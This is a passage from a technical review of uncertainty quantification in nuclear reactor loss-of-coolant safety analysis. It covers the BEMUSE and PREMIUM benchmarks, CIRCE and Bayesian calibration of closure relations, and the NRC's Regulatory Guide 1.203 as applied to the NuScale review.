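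In Phase II, the groups made best-estimate calculations of L2-5, dividing LOFT into between 82 and 673 volumes. Their predicted peak cladding temperatures ranged from 970 to 1250 K. In the experiment, the cladding temperature peaked twice, at 1062 K during blowdown and 1077 K later. Every calculation passed the programme's accuracy test, a Fourier-based score of the kind later used for ISP-50, although their peaks differed by up to 280 K. The organisers noted that the spread was smaller than in ISP-13, the blind exercise on the same experiment two decades earlier, and credited better codes and especially better technique. But the measurements had been public all that time, which would have narrowed the spread anyway.

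The groups also changed the same inputs by the same amounts, one at a time, to see how far the PCT moved. The largest increase was 731 K in one Czech group's calculations and 270 K in those of CEA, the French atomic energy commission. Sometimes the same change raised the PCT in one group's calculations and lowered it in another's. Some of the prescribed changes were unrealistically large, such as cutting the fuel's conductivity to 40% of its normal value, and took the codes outside the conditions they had been tested for. Still, the exercise showed that groups using identical input ranges could get different bands.

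Phase III added the bands. Ten groups took part fully, and each gave a lower bound meant to fall below the 5th percentile and an upper bound meant to exceed the 95th, both with 95% confidence. These are the results for four quantities:

| Result | Measured | Narrowest band | Widest band | Groups whose band missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First temperature peak | 1062 K | 138 K | 471 K | UPC |
| Second temperature peak | 1077 K | 127 K | 599 K | PSI |
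| Accumulators start to inject | 16.8 s | 0.7 s | 15.5 s | KAERI, KINS, PSI, UPC |
| Core completely quenched | 66 s | 10 s | More than 78 s | None |

The two temperature misses differ in their implications for safety. The lower bound calculated by UPC, the Technical University of Catalonia, was above the measured first peak, so UPC overestimated the temperature. The upper bound calculated by PSI, a Swiss research institute, was below the measured second peak, so a regulator relying on it would have believed the fuel was cooler than it was.

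Each band may leave out up to a tenth of outcomes, so one miss in ten for each peak is about what we should expect, but four in ten for the accumulators is too many. All four groups calculated that the pressure would fall faster than it did, so they predicted that the tanks would inject too early. Pisa's band contained the measured time only because it was three times as wide as any other. The pressure was dropping steeply, so CIAU's allowance for timing errors produced a pressure band up to 5 MPa wide.

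Every miss in the table came from a group that had chosen its inputs with a PIRT. The South Korean institutes KAERI and KINS, along with PSI and UPC, had each used one, often drawing on the CSAU list, and had kept 13 to 24 inputs. The five other sampling groups tried to include everything that might matter and had 31 to 64. KAERI had drawn up its list with cladding temperature in mind, so its poor pressure band is unsurprising. Four groups are too few to condemn the ranking method, and some of them had kept their lists short because they lacked the resources to quantify more inputs, which may have hurt their work in other ways too. Even so, the short lists did worse in this comparison, and Wilks's formula had already removed the original reason for keeping them short.

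### Why the same statistics gave different bands

The organisers also compared the bands over the whole course of the test. They called a band narrow if it was less than 300 K wide and wide if it exceeded 500 K:

| Group | Code | Uncertain inputs | Code runs | Temperature band | Contains the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRS | ATHLET | 49 | 100 | Narrow | Yes |
| NRI-2 | ATHLET | 64 | 60 | Wide | Yes |
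| CEA | CATHARE | 52 | 100 | Wide | Yes |
| IRSN | CATHARE | 42 | 59 | Medium | Except briefly near 50 s |
| KAERI | MARS | 14 | 100 | Wide | Yes |
| KINS | RELAP5 | 13 | 59 | Wide | Yes |
| NRI-1 | RELAP5 | 31 | 59 | Medium | Yes |
| UPC | RELAP5 | 14 | 100 | Narrow | No |
| PSI | TRACE | 24 | 150 | Narrow | No |
| Pisa | RELAP5 | None | – | Medium | Yes |

The width of each group's band depended on which inputs the group included and how far it let them vary, not on the number of inputs. KINS had the fewest inputs and one of the widest bands, while GRS had 49 inputs and one of the narrowest.

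The nine sampling groups considered more than 150 different inputs in all. Only two, decay heat and film boiling (heat transfer through a layer of vapour on a hot surface), appeared on every list. The lists varied only partly because different codes need different inputs. UPC, for instance, left out the uncertainty in critical heat flux, which the other eight groups all included.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between GRS and NRI-2, one of two teams from the Czech nuclear research institute at Řež. Both used ATHLET, though in different versions. NRI-2 copied 48 of the GRS inputs with the same distributions and added 16 of its own. Its uncertainty band was wide, whereas the GRS band was narrow. Several of the added inputs were influential, including the conductivity and heat capacity of the fuel. GRS had not varied any material properties. NRI-2 also made fewer runs and used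 the most extreme ones as its bounds, which would have widened its band somewhat. The narrow GRS band still contained the measurements, partly because the best-estimate calculation happened to be close to them. An analyst calculating a plant cannot know whether the best estimate is that close.

Groups that agreed on an input could still disagree about its range. LOFT's documentation gives an uncertainty for the reactor's initial power. Most groups read the figure as two standard deviations, but NRI-1, the institute's other team, read it as one, which made its distribution twice as wide. The groups differed more fundamentally over closure relations. CEA attributed the entire discrepancy between its code and film boiling experiments to the film boiling formula. GRS attributed its discrepancy to several formulas, so each got a smaller range. Both choices are defensible, and the experiments alone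 cannot show which is right.

Both the position and the width of an input's range affect the result. A multiplier on film boiling between 0.5 and 2 has the same width as one between 0.1 and 1.6, but the second allows much poorer cooling and so a higher upper bound on temperature. KINS let the conductance of the gap between pellet and cladding rise to 3.1 times its normal value, which cools the fuel and reduces the lower bound. Its uncertainty band was over 500 K wide, yet its upper bound was only about 50 K above its best estimate. That difference, which is the one that matters to a regulator, reached about 300 K for the other groups.

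A few outlying runs can also widen an uncertainty band. KAERI's lower bound came from one or two runs out of 100, in which the cladding hardly heated up. The organisers suspected a bifurcation, in which a small change in input makes the calculated accident unfold differently.

Some of the spread between the ten groups' results was sampling noise. Their upper bounds differed by up to 150 K for the first temperature peak and 200 K for the second. Five groups later made many more runs, typically about 1,000, and calculated how much the bound would change if they repeated the analysis with new random numbers. With 59 runs, the upper bound on a temperature peak could vary by more than 200 K, so chance could account for a fair part of the spread. The organisers recommended 150 to 200 runs. IRSN also discarded 11 of its 59 runs because they crashed after reflood had begun. The remaining 48 support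 at most about 91% confidence, even if the crashes were unrelated to temperature.

The shape of the distributions mattered less. When CEA replaced all its bell curves with uniform distributions, the upper bound on the first peak rose by 30 K. Cutting off the tails of the bell curves at two standard deviations lowered it by 15 K. These results mildly support the CSAU group's choice of uniform distributions, though CEA tested this on only one experiment with one code.

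L2-5 was also an easy case in some respects. The core was completely quenched after about 65 seconds, compared with 200 to 450 seconds in a typical plant, so errors had less time to build up. Some ranges were also chosen specifically for LOFT. CEA and PSI deliberately left out the full-scale UPTF results on bypass because LOFT is much smaller. That makes sense for predicting LOFT, but a successful band there is weak evidence of how well the same team would do on a plant.

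### Fourteen bands for Zion

There were no measurements for the plant, so the groups' results could be compared only with one another. In Phase IV the groups made their best-estimate calculations from a common description, and the organisers supplied ready-made input files for RELAP5 and TRACE. The PCTs ranged from 1185 K (the Japanese group JNES) to 1326 K (the Russian design bureau Gidropress), which was half the spread for LOFT. Sharing input files would produce some of that agreement even if the files were wrong.

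After the trouble with ranges in Phase III, the organisers of Phase V also drew up a common list of 20 uncertain inputs, with a range and distribution for each. The list covered the fuel, the pumps, the emergency water and the state of the plant before the break. It left out coefficients from closure relations because these differ from code to code. The groups were supposed to add their own, but Gidropress, JNES and PSI did not.

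All fourteen bands for the PCT overlapped only between 1221 and 1238 K, a range of 17 K. At least one group therefore had an upper bound of 1238 K, 88 K below Gidropress's best estimate of 1326 K, and at least one other had a lower bound of 1221 K, 36 K above JNES's best estimate. The first group put 95% of outcomes below 1238 K, while Gidropress considered 1326 K the most likely result, so they cannot both be nearly right.

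The organisers attributed the small overlap to differences between the best estimates and to three groups' omission of the closure relations. Those groups may have missed important inputs. In the programme's ranking, the most influential inputs for cladding temperature included critical heat flux and film boiling, which were not on the common list, as well as fuel conductivity, containment pressure and the power after shutdown, which were.

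### Mature methods and scattered results

The Phase VI report calls the methods "mature for application, including licensing processes", but a few sentences later it says that the differences between groups "raise concerns about the validity of the results". Glaeser and colleagues repeat both statements and try to reconcile them. They argue that the participants differed in knowledge and experience, so it is acceptable that they did not produce fourteen identical uncertainty bands. They add that conservative calculations by different users would also vary.

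The argument about experience can justify a wider band, since an analyst who knows less about film boiling ought to give it a wider range. But it can't justify the narrower bands that some groups got for Zion by leaving uncertainties out, because less knowledge should never produce a lower upper bound. The comparison with conservative analysis is fair, but a realistic analysis may leave less margin to absorb a user's mistake.

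The procedure can reasonably be called "mature". Groups in many countries carried it out with several codes, the statistics are sound, and the Pisa method, which shares almost none of the same assumptions, gave comparable temperature bands for LOFT. The organisers had set out to judge whether the methods were practical and to promote their use, and there is good evidence that the methods are practical. They were already used in licensing in the United States, Brazil, South Korea and the Netherlands. In Brazil, the Pisa method had served as a check on the manufacturer's analysis of the Angra-2 plant.

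The evidence that the bands are correct is much weaker. For LOFT, eight of the ten groups produced bands that contained the measured temperatures, but all ten were tested against the same experiment, whose results they knew, and a band 500 K wide is unlikely to miss the measurements. Two of the three narrow bands failed to contain them. The narrow bands are the most relevant to licensing because an applicant with little margin needs one.

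Licensing has protections that BEMUSE lacked. A manufacturer usually develops one method over many years and tests it against far more than one experiment. It also has to justify each input range to a reviewer, who ought to notice if the closure relations are missing. The regulator's review of the inputs is therefore part of the method. Without it, two competent teams could apply the same formula to the same plant and disagree by more than 100 K about the upper bound, and the statistics would not show which team to believe.

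In the 1990s, UMS had traced its disagreements to the choice of inputs and ranges, and BEMUSE reached much the same conclusion more than a decade later. The agency's Phase VI report recommended an exercise on that problem alone, in which groups would derive the ranges for closure relations by comparing codes with experiments instead of relying on expert judgement. This recommendation led to a new project called PREMIUM.

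## Estimating the uncertainty of closure relations from experiments

BEMUSE showed that competent teams could disagree widely about how wrong a closure relation might be. Measuring the error directly would resolve such disagreements, but this is rarely possible. For example, no instrument measures the heat transfer coefficient of a rod cooled by steam and droplets. Experimenters measure the rod's temperature, and a code calculates that temperature from the coefficient, the steam flow, the droplet size and many other quantities. If the rod is 40 K cooler than predicted, the heat transfer formula may underestimate the coefficient, or more droplets may be reaching the rod than the code calculates.

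Inverse uncertainty quantification works backwards from such differences to the errors in the closure relations. Even a closure relation that fitted its original data well needs this analysis, because its accuracy is unknown under other conditions (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2021, *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters*). Where no separate-effect test exists for a closure relation, analysts must use tests in which several act together, and must estimate all their errors at once.

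### Multipliers and the CIRCE method

Analysts usually express the error as a multiplier. They leave the formula alone and multiply its result by a number λ:

h_used = λ × h_formula

Setting the multiplier λ to 1 leaves the formula unchanged, and setting it to 1.2 gives 20% more heat transfer. Analysts express uncertainty about the formula as a probability distribution for λ, which they can sample like any other input. Because λ scales the formula equally under all conditions, it cannot correct a formula that overpredicts at low pressure and underpredicts at high pressure.

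CEA developed a method called CIRCE to estimate these distributions for its code CATHARE. Damblin and Gaillard (2019), in *Bayesian inference and non-linear extensions of the CIRCE method*, set out its assumptions. Each test has its own value of λ, which nobody observes, and these values follow a normal or log-normal distribution. The code's result changes in proportion to λ, or to its logarithm. In the simpler case, the measured value in test i differs from the unmodified code's prediction by

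dᵢ = sᵢ(λᵢ − 1) + εᵢ

where sᵢ is the change in the code's result per unit change in λ, and εᵢ is an experimental error of known typical size. CIRCE finds the mean and standard deviation of λ that make the observed differences most probable.

Suppose 10% more heat transfer lowers the calculated peak temperature in a rig by 20 K, so s is −200 K, and the experimental error has a standard deviation of 10 K. Five tests give peaks that differ from the prediction by −40, −30, −10, +10 and +20 K. The multipliers λ that would explain these differences are 1.20, 1.15, 1.05, 0.95 and 0.90, with a mean of 1.05 and a variance of 0.013. Experimental error alone would produce a variance of (10/200)², or 0.0025. CIRCE attributes the remaining 0.0105 to the closure relation, which gives λ a standard deviation of about 0.10 and a 95% range of roughly 0.85 to 1.25.

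The linear assumption makes this easy to calculate, but it can fail during reflood. A little more heat transfer may let a rod rewet much earlier, so the slope at λ = 1 may poorly predict the temperature at λ = 1.3. Damblin and Gaillard remove the assumption by fitting a fast statistical approximation to the code's results. They also note that CIRCE's usual 95% range ignores the uncertainty from having few tests, which would be a serious omission with only five. Their Bayesian version estimates that uncertainty too.

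### Bayesian calibration and the discrepancy term

Most Bayesian calibration starts from a different assumption, which is that λ has one true value shared by every test. The analyst describes what is known about it beforehand as a prior distribution, then updates that with the data:

p(λ | data) ∝ p(data | λ) × p(λ)

To calculate how probable the data are for each λ, the analyst needs a model of the errors. The usual one comes from a 2001 paper by the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan:

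measurement = code(λ) + δ + ε

Here ε is measurement noise and δ is model discrepancy, the error that comes from the form of the model and would remain even if λ were correct. A code that ignores the decline in fuel conductivity with age has this kind of error.

Take the same rig, and a single test that is 40 K cooler than predicted. The analyst's prior for λ is a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the analyst assumes there is no discrepancy, the test alone suggests that λ is 1.2, with a standard deviation of 10/200, or 0.05. The updated mean weights the prior and the test by the inverse of their variances, which are 25 and 400:

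λ = (25 × 1.0 + 400 × 1.2) / 425 ≈ 1.19

The new standard deviation is 1/√425, or about 0.05.

Now suppose the formula was right, and the rod was cooler because the grids that hold the rods in place improved the cooling, an effect the code does not model. The true λ is then 1.0, almost four standard deviations from the estimate. Nine more tests with the same result would move the estimate to 1.20 and shrink its standard deviation to 0.016, so the analyst would be much more certain of a wrong value.

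This mistake does no harm in the rig, because the false multiplier makes up for the missing effect of the grids, but it can do harm in a plant. If each 10% increase in heat transfer lowers the plant's peak temperature by 40 K, a multiplier of 1.2 lowers it by 80 K. If the grids actually lower it by only 40 K, the prediction is 40 K too low.

Allowing for discrepancy gives a more realistic estimate. If the analyst thinks δ could typically be 40 K in either direction, the combined error has a standard deviation of √(10² + 40²), or 41 K. The single test then gives λ a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.14, and the true value is well inside that range. Ten tests under the same conditions still leave the standard deviation at 0.14, because averaging reduces noise but not an error that all the tests share. The data fit equally well with a λ of 1.2 and no discrepancy, a λ of 1.0 and a discrepancy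 of −40 K, or a λ of 0.9 and a discrepancy of −60 K. Only the analyst's prior assumptions make one combination more probable than another.

Damblin and Gaillard leave δ out of CIRCE partly for this reason. They presume that most of the gap between code and experiment comes from the closure relations, and they warn that adding a discrepancy term can make the parameters impossible to identify. Wang, Wu and Kozlowski (2023), in *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification by Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, warn of the opposite mistake, ignoring a real discrepancy and fitting the parameters to it. Both warnings are sound, and tests under other conditions can help to distinguish parameter error from model discrepancy. If heat transfer affected the peak twice as strongly in another test, a wrong multiplier would produce a gap of 80 K there, while a constant discrepancy would still produce 40 K. To use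 this comparison, however, the analyst has to know that the discrepancy is constant.

### How the fitted ranges performed in PREMIUM

PREMIUM, which ran from 2012 to 2015, tried several inverse methods on reflood. NEA's *Post-BEMUSE Reflood Model Input Uncertainty Methods (PREMIUM) Benchmark* (2017) describes how 16 organisations fitted their uncertainty ranges to six tests in FEBA, a German rig with 25 full-length, electrically heated rods. The experimenters heated the rods to about 800°C and let in cold water from below at 3.8 or 5.8 cm per second and about 2 to 6 bar. The teams mostly fitted multipliers on the heat transfer from the rods and on the friction and heat transfer between steam and water.

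They then put the fitted ranges back into their codes and calculated bands for the same six tests. Next they predicted six tests in PERICLES, a French rig, without seeing the results. PERICLES has 357 rods in three assemblies side by side, and in four of the tests the middle assembly had more power than its neighbours. Its pressures and flow rates were within FEBA's range or close to it. The main difference from FEBA was that water and steam could flow sideways between hotter and cooler assemblies.

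Half of the 16 sets of ranges came from CIRCE. The University of Pisa's method changes one input at a time until a Fourier-based accuracy score worsens by a set amount. GRS and the Belgian company Tractebel adjusted their ranges until the calculated bands enclosed the data. IRSN used DIPE, which varies an input and counts how many measured points the calculations cover.

Three teams used the same version of CATHARE, so differences between versions of the code cannot explain their disagreement:

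| Team | Method | Multiplier on heat transfer from the rods | Multiplier on friction between steam and water | Bands contained the PERICLES data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | CIRCE | 0.73–1.44 | 0.73–0.77 | No |
| Bel V (Belgium) | CIRCE | 0.69–1.78 | 0.076–0.079 | No |
| IRSN | DIPE | 0.58–1.56 | 0.1–7.3 | Yes |

The heat transfer ranges are fairly similar, but the friction ranges differ widely. CEA and IRSN fitted a multiplier on the same friction formula, and CEA's highest value was 5% above its lowest, while IRSN's was 73 times its lowest. Bel V applied its multiplier to friction more generally and reduced friction by 92%, with almost no uncertainty. The coordinator of the fitting phase estimated that FEBA's pressure-drop measurements were accurate only to about 10%, and NEA calls ranges as narrow as CEA's and Bel V's physically unrealistic.

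CIRCE's arithmetic can produce such a range. If all five tests in the invented rig had been about 40 K cooler than predicted, the method would have moved the multiplier to 1.2, leaving hardly any scatter. Bel V's multiplier may similarly have compensated for an error elsewhere in the model. The organisers thought CIRCE and DIPE gave different results mainly because they treat dependence between parameters differently, though they found the question very complex.

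Heat transfer ranges also varied a lot between teams using other codes. The Finnish institute VTT let heat transfer to steam fall to a twentieth of the formula's value, although heat transfer to steam alone is comparatively well understood. One RELAP5 user's range was entirely below 1 and another's was entirely above it, but their multipliers applied to different sets of formulas.

Each band was supposed to contain about 95% of the measurements. The results were:

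| | FEBA, used for fitting | PERICLES, predicted blind |
|---|---|---|
| All selected measurements inside the bands | 83% | 65% |
| Cladding temperatures inside the bands | 88% | 60% |
| Quench times inside the bands | 77% | 70% |
| Teams whose bands contained the data throughout, or nearly so | 7 of 17 | 6 of 16 |

The bands covered too few of the measurements even in the tests used for fitting. Some teams had fitted their ranges to temperatures but not to the time at which the rods quenched, and their bands missed the quench times. Coverage was much lower in PERICLES. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the predictions, bands with 65% coverage would have to be about twice as wide to reach 95%. This estimate is rough because the average combines very different teams and many predictions were off centre.

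All six teams that succeeded with PERICLES had wide or very wide bands. GRS also had very wide bands, but they missed the data because its reference calculation was so far off. PSI succeeded in both rigs without a formal inverse method. Its analysts chose ranges for 26 inputs by judgement and from the literature, then narrowed them by comparing the calculations with FEBA by eye. PREMIUM was meant to reduce reliance on expert judgement, but it gave no evidence that formal fitting predicted a new rig better than judgement checked against data.

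The benchmark did produce useful advice about the methods. CIRCE can recalibrate a code by moving the centre of each multiplier away from 1. Some teams compared predictions with and without this step, and those for PERICLES were better without it. NEA therefore recommends against it, arguing that it conflicts with a code's status as a best-estimate tool. NEA also concluded that a fitted range applies only together with the ranges of the other parameters fitted with it. An analyst who combines CEA's friction range with another team's heat transfer range has no evidence for the combination.

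*Development of Methodology for Evaluation of Uncertainties* (Kovtonyuk, 2014) reported more encouraging results for the Pisa method, which it applied to FEBA, PERICLES and the British rig ACHILLES with both RELAP5 and CATHARE. Most of the resulting bands covered the measured peak temperature, and Kovtonyuk concluded that the method did not depend on the code, the geometry or the test conditions. But the check compared the measured peak with the top of the band, so a very wide band would pass easily. The method also gives a range for each input but no probability distribution.

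### SAPIUM's guidance and its first trial

Wu and colleagues blame PREMIUM's scattered results mainly on the lack of agreed practice. Teams had made their own choices about which parameters to fit, which measurements to fit them to and how to judge success. A follow-up project, SAPIUM, ran from 2017 to 2019 to write common guidance, which appeared as NEA's *SAPIUM* (2023). It treats inverse quantification as one process with five elements:

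1. Specify the problem and its requirements.
2. Assemble the experiments and assess whether they suit it.
3. Choose the simulation model and assess it.
4. Quantify the input uncertainties.
5. Validate them.

Much of this resembles CSAU, which also begins with the accident and measures the code's errors later. The main addition is explicit attention to the choice of experiments. In this field, a set of tests is "adequate" if each test is representative of the accident and together they cover the accident's conditions.

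ATRIUM was set up to apply SAPIUM's guidance to cases, which SAPIUM itself had not done. It began in 2022 with 21 institutions from 11 countries. *How to quantify uncertainties in thermal-hydraulic simulations for nuclear safety?* (Ghione, Sargentini and Damblin, 2025) reports its findings up to November 2025. The first exercise concerned critical flow, the greatest rate at which water and steam can escape through a break. The participants agreed on which experiments were most and least representative but found it harder to judge whether the whole set was complete.

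They agreed less on which tests to use for fitting. Most discarded tests with short nozzles, often because their codes predicted them badly, though some gave no reason. Discarding tests because a code predicts them badly makes the code look more accurate, since it removes the largest errors. It is defensible only if the accident under study cannot produce the kind of flow in those tests. CEA had a better case than most because it had rated the short nozzles least representative before it ran the simulations.

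The second exercise dealt with heat transfer after vapour has blanketed a hot surface. Four participants ranked tests at THTF, a rod bundle at Oak Ridge, as the least representative of the available data, and three ranked them the most representative. A bundle resembles a reactor core more closely than a single heated tube, but its individual processes are harder to separate. The participants disagreed most about how well the tests separated the effects and how well the codes could reproduce the tests. Ghione and colleagues think the guidance reduces expert judgement and forces experts to justify their choices, but do not claim it produces agreement.

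### Letting the parameters vary between experiments

ATRIUM's organisers checked whether at least 95% of the measured points fell inside each participant's bands. The clearest result was that, in both exercises, only hierarchical methods passed. These methods, which include CIRCE and some Bayesian methods, let a parameter take a different value in each experiment and estimate how those values are distributed.

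If λ must have a single value, the five invented tests give an estimate of 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05/√5, or 0.022, assuming the analyst had no prior preference. The 95% range is 1.01 to 1.09, which contains only one of the five multipliers that would explain the tests. More tests would narrow this range further. CIRCE's range of 0.85 to 1.25 contains all five multipliers, and with more tests it would settle at the actual spread between experiments. The narrow range is suitable for estimating the average value of λ, but in a safety analysis the analyst needs to know how far the next case could be from that average.

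CEA's fit to the critical-flow tests excluded the shortest nozzles. For the remaining tests, CATHARE's error in the flow rate averaged 1.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.5%. Explaining that modest scatter required a 95% range of 0.53 to 3.72 for the multiplier on flashing (the rate at which depressurised water turns to steam) and 0.50 to 1.93 for the multiplier on friction between the water and the wall. These ranges are wide because the flow rate is not very sensitive to either formula. When CEA ran the code with both ranges, the resulting bands contained all but three of the 275 measurements used in the fit. In an accident where the result depended more strongly on flashing, the same range could produce a band too wide to be useful.

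CEA also checked the linear assumption for each test. In 48 tests the flow did not respond in proportion to the logarithm of the multiplier, so CEA excluded them from the fit and used them for validation.

Wang and colleagues compared a hierarchical Bayesian model with a single-value one, using TRACE and measurements of the proportion of steam in a full-size boiling water reactor fuel assembly. They report that the hierarchical model estimated the parameters better and was less likely to overfit. This is partly because an unmodelled error in one group of tests can shift that group's parameters without shifting the other groups'. If all the groups share the same error, as in the example with the grids, the hierarchical model cannot detect it either.

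### Fast substitutes for whole transients

Bayesian methods usually need thousands or tens of thousands of code results, so analysts often replace the code with a surrogate, a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of runs. The CSAU group's response surface was an early example, but it predicted only single temperatures. Test measurements are curves covering minutes or hours, which contain much more information.

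Yao, Yee and Lien (2026), in *A differentiable PCA–GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification*, built a surrogate that predicts entire temperature and flow curves for NACIE, an Italian loop in which density differences circulate about a tonne of molten lead and bismuth. One run of their simulator took 6 to 15 minutes. They ran it for well-spread combinations of the uncertain inputs and looked for patterns shared by the resulting curves. Five patterns accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts how much of each pattern a new combination of inputs will produce, and added the patterns in those amounts to rebuild the curves.

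The surrogate's typical error was below 2%, and it made each comparison with the data about 3,000 times faster. At ten minutes a run, 10,000 simulator runs in sequence would take about 70 days. The surrogate would need about half an hour once the training runs were complete. It is also smooth, so a computer can calculate which direction to change the inputs to improve the fit. The commercial simulator does not provide this information. After calibration, the predictions had less bias and narrower bands, and they agreed better with measurements, including some not used in the fit.

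Model discrepancy remains a problem however fast the calculation runs. Yao and colleagues combine discrepancy and measurement noise into a single error whose size is proportional to the predicted value, and they estimate the proportion from the data. They treat errors at different times as independent. They acknowledge that real errors are correlated and keep only one time step in 30 to reduce the problem, but this still leaves more than 600 points per curve. If the simulator is slightly wrong in the same direction throughout a test, the calculation treats that one error as hundreds of independent errors that mostly average out. The estimated uncertainty can therefore be too small, for the same reason that ten identical tests misled the analyst of the invented rig.

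The four physical inputs in this study were the error in the heater power, the loop's resistance to flow, its heat loss to the room and the conductivity of the powder layer in its heat exchanger. These mostly describe NACIE itself, so their fitted values would be of little use for a reactor. The technique could also be applied to closure relations in water reactor codes, but reflood would be a harder case because a small change in an input can cause a sudden quench.

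### From test rigs to a plant

PREMIUM gives the most direct evidence on whether uncertainty ranges transfer between facilities, and it is discouraging. Ranges fitted to data from one electrically heated rod bundle did poorly in another, PERICLES, at similar pressures and flow rates. Gaps in the description of PERICLES and poor reference calculations caused some of the problem, but a plant analyst faces similar difficulties, along with much larger differences in size and geometry.

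The change of model was part of the problem. CEA and Bel V switched to three-dimensional models for PERICLES, and their uncertainty bands missed the data. IRSN kept the one-dimensional model it had used for the FEBA fit, because a model with sideways flow would have needed closure relations that the FEBA tests provided no information about. However, plant calculations often need the extra dimensions to represent the downcomer or a core with uneven power.

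The results from ATRIUM are better so far. CEA selected three tests from Marviken, a much larger facility in Sweden, for its validation set, and its critical-flow ranges contained every measurement in that set. No participant had used Marviken data for fitting. This supports applying the ranges to a larger facility for one process with one code, though CEA considered the Marviken tests less representative than the others.

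Even a hierarchical method assumes that the plant resembles another experiment from the same population. This assumption can fail, as it did for emergency coolant bypass, where TRAC overpredicted how much water got through the smallest downcomers and underpredicted it at full size. A distribution fitted only to the small rigs would have implied a bias in the wrong direction for the plant. More tests of the same size would not have corrected this, but larger tests did. For processes without larger tests, analysts can widen the range to allow for scale, but they have to choose the extra width by judgement.

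ATRIUM's last exercise applies the fitted ranges to a calculation of a medium-sized break at the Japanese rig LSTF, where several processes interact. In November 2025 Ghione and colleagues were expecting 13 contributions. The exercise can show whether ranges from simpler tests remain valid for a complete cooling system, but LSTF is much smaller than a plant, so applying the ranges at full size will still require extrapolation. Others are still working on the methods. GRS (2025) examined reflood tests from FEBA, PERICLES and the American FLECHT programme, and listed improvements its own inverse method needs, including a larger set of experiments.

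## Regulatory Guide 1.203 and the current US licensing rules

A fitted range for a closure relation covers only one part of a licensing calculation, but the NRC has to judge everything that produces the final number, including the code, the inputs and any work done outside the code. US rules call all of this an evaluation model. In December 2005 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.203, which explains how to build and check an evaluation model. It had announced a draft five years earlier in *Reports and guidance documents; availability, etc* (2000). The guide's procedure is called the Evaluation Model Development and Assessment Process (EMDAP).

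EMDAP keeps much of CSAU's logic but applies it to most accidents in a licence application, and to conservative models as well as realistic ones. Under the NRC's companion plan for its reviewers, a best-estimate loss-of-coolant analysis should include an estimate of uncertainty, while an analysis under Appendix K should produce demonstrably conservative results.

### Twenty steps in four elements

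The NRC's draft *Safety Evaluation Report* on Topical Report TR-0516-49422, a staff review of a new reactor's accident model, summarises the guide's six principles. Four became the elements of EMDAP, and the other two, quality assurance and documentation, apply throughout the process.

| Element | Steps |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 1. Specify the purpose, accident and plant; 2. choose the figures of merit; 3. identify the components, phases and processes to model; 4. rank the processes |
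| Assessment base | 5. Set objectives for the test data; 6. analyse scaling; 7. find existing tests or run new ones; 8. evaluate distortions and the effect of size; 9. determine experimental uncertainties |
| Model development | 10. Make a development plan; 11. set the model's structure; 12. develop or adopt closure relations |
| Adequacy | 13–15. Check the closure relations' origin, accuracy and validity at plant size; 16–19. check the equations, the components, the whole system and the effect of scale on it; 20. determine biases and uncertainties |

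Steps 1 to 4 establish what the model must be able to calculate. In steps 5 to 9, analysts work out which ratios must be the same in a test rig as in the plant, such as the ratio of heat produced to heat removed, and look for tests that match them. If a highly ranked process has no suitable data, they may need a new experiment. They also estimate how much each rig distorts the accident. For LOFT, they would have to consider whether its low coolant flow made the fuel more or less likely to rewet.

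Developers then build or adapt the model in steps 10 to 12. Analysts check it from the bottom up by examining each important closure relation, comparing it with separate-effect tests and asking whether it still holds at full size. They also check the model from the top down, starting with the equations and their numerical solution and then comparing the whole model with integral tests.

Separate-effect tests can expose errors that cancel out in an integral test. An integral test is more likely to show that the user has divided the downcomer badly, which can give a poor result even when the closure relations are accurate.

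### What changed from CSAU

The CSAU group chose TRAC in its fourth step, before it selected the tests, and then assessed the code's error. EMDAP starts with the figures of merit and the need for data. Analysts following EMDAP would ideally identify dissolved nitrogen, which TRAC could not model, as a modeling requirement before they chose a code.

After step 20, the applicant must decide explicitly whether the model is adequate for its purpose. If it isn't, the applicant returns to the element where the problem arose, for example to get more data or replace a closure relation, and repeats the affected checks. The CSAU group added corrections for TRAC's known faults, but under EMDAP the developers would have to consider whether those faults made the model inadequate and needed repair.

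The new order is easier to follow for a new code than for an existing one. Most applicants already own a code and years of test results, so they may be tempted to write requirements that the code can meet. The guide also sets no single numerical error limit for all models, so the adequacy decision still depends on judgement.

### How much work a model needs

A full EMDAP for every minor revision would be wasteful. The guide grades the work by four attributes:

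- how new the model is compared with accepted ones
- how complex the accident is
- how conservative the model is
- how far changes to the plant's design or operation require new analysis

An updated formula in an approved code may need only the checks it affects, while a new reactor with unfamiliar cooling equipment may need all 20 steps. Processes that the ranking table rates as highly important to safety need the strongest evidence. A very conservative model can need less work on uncertainty, but only if the applicant can show that the model's assumptions make the result worse.

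The choice between conservative and realistic analysis is not all or nothing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes four options in its safety guide on accident analysis:

| Option | Code | Availability of safety equipment | Starting and boundary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conservative | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative |
| 2. Combined | Realistic | Conservative | Conservative |
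| 3. Best estimate plus uncertainty | Realistic | Conservative | Mostly realistic, with uncertainty |
| 4. Fully realistic | Realistic | Realistic | Realistic |

Appendix K falls under option 1, and the CSAU demonstration falls under option 3. Even under option 3, analysts usually assume that a piece of safety equipment has failed.

### The NuScale review

NuScale's small reactor shows how the process works for an unfamiliar design. Natural circulation drives the coolant, so the reactor has no main pumps or the large pipes of a conventional plant. The reactor vessel sits inside a steel containment vessel partly immersed in a pool. After a small pipe breaks, valves open between the two vessels. Steam leaves the reactor vessel, condenses on the cold containment wall and flows back as water, without pumps or electrical power.

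NuScale had an approved model for a version of the reactor producing 160 MW of heat. In January 2023, it submitted a revised model for a 250 MW version with the same number of fuel assemblies and nearly the same dimensions. The findings below come from the draft evaluation that the NRC staff prepared in January 2025 for the agency's advisory committee.

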